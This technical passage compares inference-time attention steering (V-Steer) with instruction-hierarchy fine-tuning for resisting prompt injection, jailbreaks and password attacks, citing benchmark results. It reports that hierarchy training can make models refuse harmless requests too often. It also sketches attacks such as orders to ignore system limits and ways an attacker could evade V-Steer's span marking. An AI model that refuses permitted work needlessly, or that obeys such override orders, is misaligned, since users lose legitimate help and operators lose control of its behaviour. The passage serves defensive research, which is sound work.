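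5. **Discard every setting that breaks a limit, then take the most compliant one left.** For the whole-message variant on Llama-3.1-8B, a limit of two points on MMLU rules out the default and leaves the 25% reduction. Compliance is then 60.6% instead of 82.9%.
6. **Check refusals.** Compare jailbreak success and false refusals with and without steering, and read a sample of the replies that count as safe.
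7. **Fix the strength and test it on new material.** Use fresh prompts, different wordings of the system message and conversations of at least ten turns, and run the unsteered model on all of them too. If the setting fails here, return to step 4 and use another fresh set for the next final test.

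## How inference-time steering compares with hierarchy fine-tuning

Hierarchy fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that it ranks instructions by their source, so no program has to mark text or edit a cache at inference time. A developer who has tuned a steering method should check whether fine-tuning the model, or switching to one already trained this way, would work better.

### Learning from written examples

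Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, introduced the method at OpenAI. Their training data covers two situations:

- **Compatible instructions.** A program splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into its parts and places them in messages of different rank. The model learns to reply as if the system message had contained the whole request.
- **Conflicting instructions.** The model learns to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an order to output a greeting, the model should list the verbs in that order. Where it can't sensibly carry on, it learns to refuse.

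They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given replies, and reinforcement learning. Its robustness to attacks was up to 63% higher than that of a version trained without the hierarchy examples. They deliberately left jailbreaks, password theft and injections through tools other than a browser out of the training data, and robustness to those still rose by up to 34%. This transfer is a major attraction of training, because a developer can't list every attack in advance. However, the training also teaches the model to ignore every instruction on a web page, which would hurt an agent on tasks like AgentDyn's, where it must follow some of those instructions.

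In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built an open dataset called RealGuardrails from 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real assistants. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that conflicted with it and five that were compatible, 18,497 in all, and GPT-4o wrote the replies. For a second training stage, which used direct preference optimization (DPO), the team paired 9,968 of those replies with bad ones from Mistral 7B, a weaker model. With other chat data added, the first stage used about 151,000 examples and the second about 30,000 pairs.

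After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Llama-3.1-8B beat GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on its own hierarchy data, on all five of the paper's benchmarks. DPO seems to account for most of the improvement. On a test that fills the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, the model's score fell from 61.9% to 29.2% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 81.0% after DPO.

### Rewards from programs and constitutions

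Another approach doesn't need written replies. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Oracle*, pair each invented conflict with a small program that checks whether a reply obeys the right instruction. They combine supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They report that the trained models follow the hierarchy better and also improve on adversarial safety benchmarks that the training did not target. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also uses checkable conflicts, but prompts the model to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before it answers.

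HieraCRO, a 2026 method by Jiang and colleagues, uses written principles instead of programs. Zeng and colleagues describe it as repeated rounds of preference optimization on a large collection of system–user pairs, guided by "constitutions" that adapt the hierarchy to each context. It is the main training-based method they compare with V-Steer.

OpenAI's IH-Challenge dataset uses program checks and adds an attacker. Guo and colleagues start from an exact definition of correct behaviour. Let $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ be the set of replies that all higher-ranked roles allow, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set that satisfies role $i$. Then

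$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if any reply is in both sets}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message requires replies in English. If the user asks for French, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request. If the user asks for fewer than 50 words, a short English reply satisfies both, so the model should follow the request.

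Training works as follows:

1. A language model writes an easy task with a high-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a Python grader. The tasks are easy so that a failure reflects poor ranking rather than a lack of skill.
2. During training, an attacker model fills the slot. It tries its message on the current version of the trained model, reads the grader's result and revises the message until its budget runs out.
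3. The trained model writes several replies to the final message, and reinforcement learning favours those that pass.

After hierarchy fine-tuning, GPT-5 Mini's average over 16 hierarchy benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on an internal prompt-injection test rose from 0.44 to 1.00. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. Science and mathematics scores held steady, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's o1, as rated by judges, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, though they might matter to a company that sells a chat product.

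In another test, 127 paid workers attacked the model and refined their attempts. They broke 36.2% of tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one, or 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model screened its replies. An attacker model trained against the fixed defender succeeded more and more often, so 11.7% is not an upper limit on the attack success rate.

Most of this data sets one constraint against another, such as instructions to respond in two different languages. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) argues that training has neglected conflicts between whole tasks, where the model should perform the higher-privilege task on the text of the other task, as in the verb example. Hierarchies with more levels also need more data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*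 (2026) uses five levels, so the model must learn ten pairs of levels.

### Adding the role to every token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, change the input as well as the weights. Their method adds a learned vector for the role to the embedding of every token:

$$\mathbf{e}_t = \mathbf{E}^{\text{token}}[x_t] + \mathbf{E}^{\text{role}}[r_t]$$

where $x_t$ is the token and $r_t$ is its role (system, user, data or the model's own output). ASIDE, by contrast, applies a fixed rotation. On Llama-3-8B, four vectors of 4,096 coordinates add only 16,384 numbers, but Wu and colleagues train all the other weights too.

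Role vectors help most when the training data contains no attacks. In that setting, average robustness to four kinds of injection rose from 50.6% with special delimiters to 66.4% with role vectors. When the training data included attacks, delimiters alone reached 99.2%, leaving little room for improvement. Role vectors still raised robustness from 82.9% to 90.3% against injections placed at both the start and end of the text, which that data did not cover. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against adaptive attacks.

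Mu and colleagues retested the idea on four base models and found mostly small gains and some losses. Qwen2.5-7B's score on rule-following tests rose from 64.0% to 77.8%, but scores on most other tests moved by only a few points. The researchers also point out that the method can't be used with efficient serving software such as vLLM.

### V-Steer against trained models

Zeng and colleagues compared V-Steer with HieraCRO on the conflict setting of *IHEval*. The reminder in this table is the benchmark's prompt that states the hierarchy:

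| Method | Conflicting text marked in advance? | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 42.8 | 29.1 | 19.8 | 11.4 |
| HieraCRO | No | 65.2 | 52.5 | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| V-Steer | Yes | 63.8 | 53.8 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| V-Steer and reminder | Yes | 65.6 | 54.2 | 33.0 | 47.6 |
| Whole messages | No | 46.6 | 41.0 | 24.1 | 33.8 |
| Whole messages and reminder | No | 47.7 | 39.9 | 27.2 | 45.7 |
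| Automatic discovery | No | 46.6 | 35.3 | 30.2 | 30.7 |

With the reminder, V-Steer scores slightly higher than HieraCRO on three of the four models and 8.8 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B. Without the reminder, V-Steer scores higher only on Qwen2.5-14B. The table has no row for HieraCRO with the same reminder, which might have raised its scores too. Wallace and colleagues found that a prompt stating the hierarchy sometimes made their trained model more robust.

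The comparison by category uses other trained rivals:

| Method | Qwen: rules | Qwen: language tasks | Qwen: safety | Llama: rules | Llama: language tasks | Llama: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails, supervised only | 24.9 | 33.7 | 61.2 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 77.1 |
| RealGuardrails with DPO | 53.3 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 85.5 |
| *Beyond Oracle* | 53.5 | 47.6 | 37.6 | 54.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
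| V-Steer | 54.8 | 45.5 | 30.4 | 70.8 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| V-Steer and reminder | 48.2 | 27.4 | 46.3 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Whole messages and reminder | 47.5 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 67.6 | 31.8 | 75.4 |

Steering scores higher than fine-tuning on formatting rules, clearly on Llama-3.1-8B and by about a point on Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning scores higher on language tasks by a point or two and on safety by a wide margin. But fine-tuning does not reliably improve safety, since DPO cut Qwen's safety score from 61.2 to 20.7.

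Steering's best scores also come from different versions of the method. On Llama, plain V-Steer has the best rule score in the table, V-Steer with the reminder the best language score, and whole-message marking with the reminder the best safety score. A product would have to pick one version or detect the type of conflict first. If the three categories count equally, the best single steering method averages 59.9 on Llama and 43.6 on Qwen, while the best trained model averages 67.2 and 46.2. The claim that V-Steer matches training therefore holds against HieraCRO but not against the best trained model in this second table.

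### Whether the comparison is fair

V-Steer's largest advantage is that it got its spans from the benchmark's metadata, while HieraCRO received only the prompt. Among steering methods that need no such labels, the best scores are 47.7, 41.0, 30.2 and 45.7, in the order of the first table. These are 17.5, 11.5, 11.6 and 0.8 points below HieraCRO's scores. Using a second model to extract the spans might close much of the gap, but Zeng and colleagues report that test only for *Control Illusion*.

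Another problem is that all the models date from 2024. Either method has much less to gain on a newer model such as Gemma 4 31B, so the ranking could easily differ there.

*IHEval* is also a fixed list of prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. IH-Challenge has been tested against people and a trained attacker, but V-Steer has had no comparable test. An attacker who knew about V-Steer could try to get an instruction into the boosted span or phrase the instruction so that the program fails to mark it. Such an attack seems likely to succeed sometimes, but nobody has measured how often.

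### Shortcuts and refusals that training can teach

A trained model can score well without using roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this with system prompts that told a model to refuse certain requests, such as specific investment advice. They added an order to ignore those limits to either the user's message or the system prompt. A model that respects roles should refuse when the order is in the user's message and usually comply when it is in the system prompt.

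| GPT-3.5 | Refuses when the user gives the order | Refuses when the system prompt gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned on hierarchy data | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to a message's role. The model had apparently learned to give less weight to a certain kind of sentence regardless of role, so it would appear to follow the hierarchy in any test where only users write such sentences.

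Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples and found that it learned two shortcuts. First, it treated familiar kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as privileged wherever they appeared, and its replies barely changed when the system and user text were swapped. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of password attacks from 33% to 96%, but revealed the second shortcut, a reliance on position. In one test, the model resisted every attack when the main instruction was at the very start of the prompt, but fewer than half when a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before it.

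To separate the effect of position from that of content, one experiment changed only the position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence. The further these IDs placed the instruction from the start, the less the model treated it as privileged. This fits the role probes' finding that position outweighs the system tag. A developer can easily test any trained model for this effect by moving the key rule from the first line of the system prompt to the last and measuring compliance again.

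One remedy is to fine-tune the model with a gap of 256 or 512 between the position IDs of the system and user text. On Llama, this raised resistance to the password attacks from 33% to 62% without the swapped examples, but resistance to attacks that tried to take over the reply rose only from 33% to 37%.

Training can also make a model refuse too much. Wallace and colleagues' model became worse at answering harmless questions about its system message and at accepting harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. IH-Challenge includes tasks in which refusal counts as failure, such as one where the password is explicitly not secret. A model trained without those tasks was slightly more robust on average (95.7% against 94.1%), but it scored lower on avoiding needless refusals (83.1% against 95.0%) and on helpfulness in safety tests (61.3% against 77.3%). Robustness scores alone would therefore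 miss the problem. *HIPO* (2026), which uses constrained reinforcement learning, trains on equal numbers of conflicting and compatible prompts to avoid it.

Attackers who have a model's weights have also broken fine-tuned defences, often with high success rates.

### Steering a model that has already had the training

The two approaches could in principle work together. Mu and colleagues tested this with contrastive decoding, using a version of the prompt without the system message or, on one benchmark, without its detailed rules. They also excluded tokens that the model rated as implausible. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

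| Benchmark | Original | Contrast only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten tests of real system prompts | 47.3 | 57.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Distracting examples | 61.9 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| Rules for games and security tasks | 54.9 | 64.0 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| Password attacks | 55.5 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Checkable instructions in the system message | 66.2 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 |

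Contrastive decoding adds an average of 10.6 points to the original model and 2.0 to the trained one, while training alone adds 21.5. Even the 2.0 is probably an overestimate, because Mu and colleagues report the strongest contrast setting for each benchmark. They also tried split-softmax, a form of attention steering that boosts the whole system message, and saw little improvement from any version. Zeng and colleagues' attention steering did far better on untrained conflicts, but it also suppressed the user's constraint.

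Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern with methods that work outside the model. Repeating the privileged instruction, or having a second model rewrite the reply, made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. On the trained version, the same methods improved robustness less and reduced capability more, and some reduced both. A trained model makes fewer mistakes for a second method to correct, but that method's side effects still apply to every request.

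V-Steer might behave differently, since it acts on specific heads and can leave the model unchanged when the program finds no conflict. Zeng and colleagues did not combine it with any of the trained models in their comparison, but they suggest two hybrids. One would add a training penalty for heads that favour the lower-ranked text. The other would freeze the model and learn how much to scale each set of stored values in each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with eight sets each, so this would require learning only 256 numbers for each kind of span.

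### Choosing between them in practice

| | V-Steer | Hierarchy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply it | Anyone who runs an open-weight model and can edit its cache | The same people, model providers, and customers whose provider offers fine-tuning |
| Preparation | About 30 conflicts to set the strength, plus tests | About 180,000 examples and pairs for RealGuardrails |
| Cost per request | Almost none for decoding, plus any model call to find the spans | None beyond the normal run |
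| How to undo it | Skip the edit for that request | Return to the old weights or detach the adapter |
| Labels at run time | The conflicting text | The usual roles |

Developers can sometimes fine-tune a model that they can't steer. Wang and colleagues, for example, could fine-tune GPT-3.5 from outside OpenAI, even though customers can't edit its cache. In practice, however, many developers must choose between steering their current model and switching to one whose provider has already done the training. Switching requires no data and may cost less than building a program that reliably finds spans.

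That program is also the main hidden overhead of V-Steer. If a second model has to read every prompt, the service must pay for that call and wait for it. A fine-tuned model avoids this overhead and still lets the service reuse one cached system message across customers, which matters more as requests increase.

Steering is easier to limit to the requests that need it. An application can turn it off for a user who has permission to change the rules, or use a lower strength for translation than for formatting. Fine-tuning allows some of this flexibility if the developer keeps the changes in a separate adapter and loads it only for some requests, but the adapter is either on or off unless the serving software can also scale it. When a provider releases a new model, a developer who uses fine-tuning has to repeat the training, while one who uses V-Steer has to retune two strengths and rerun the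 tests for side effects.
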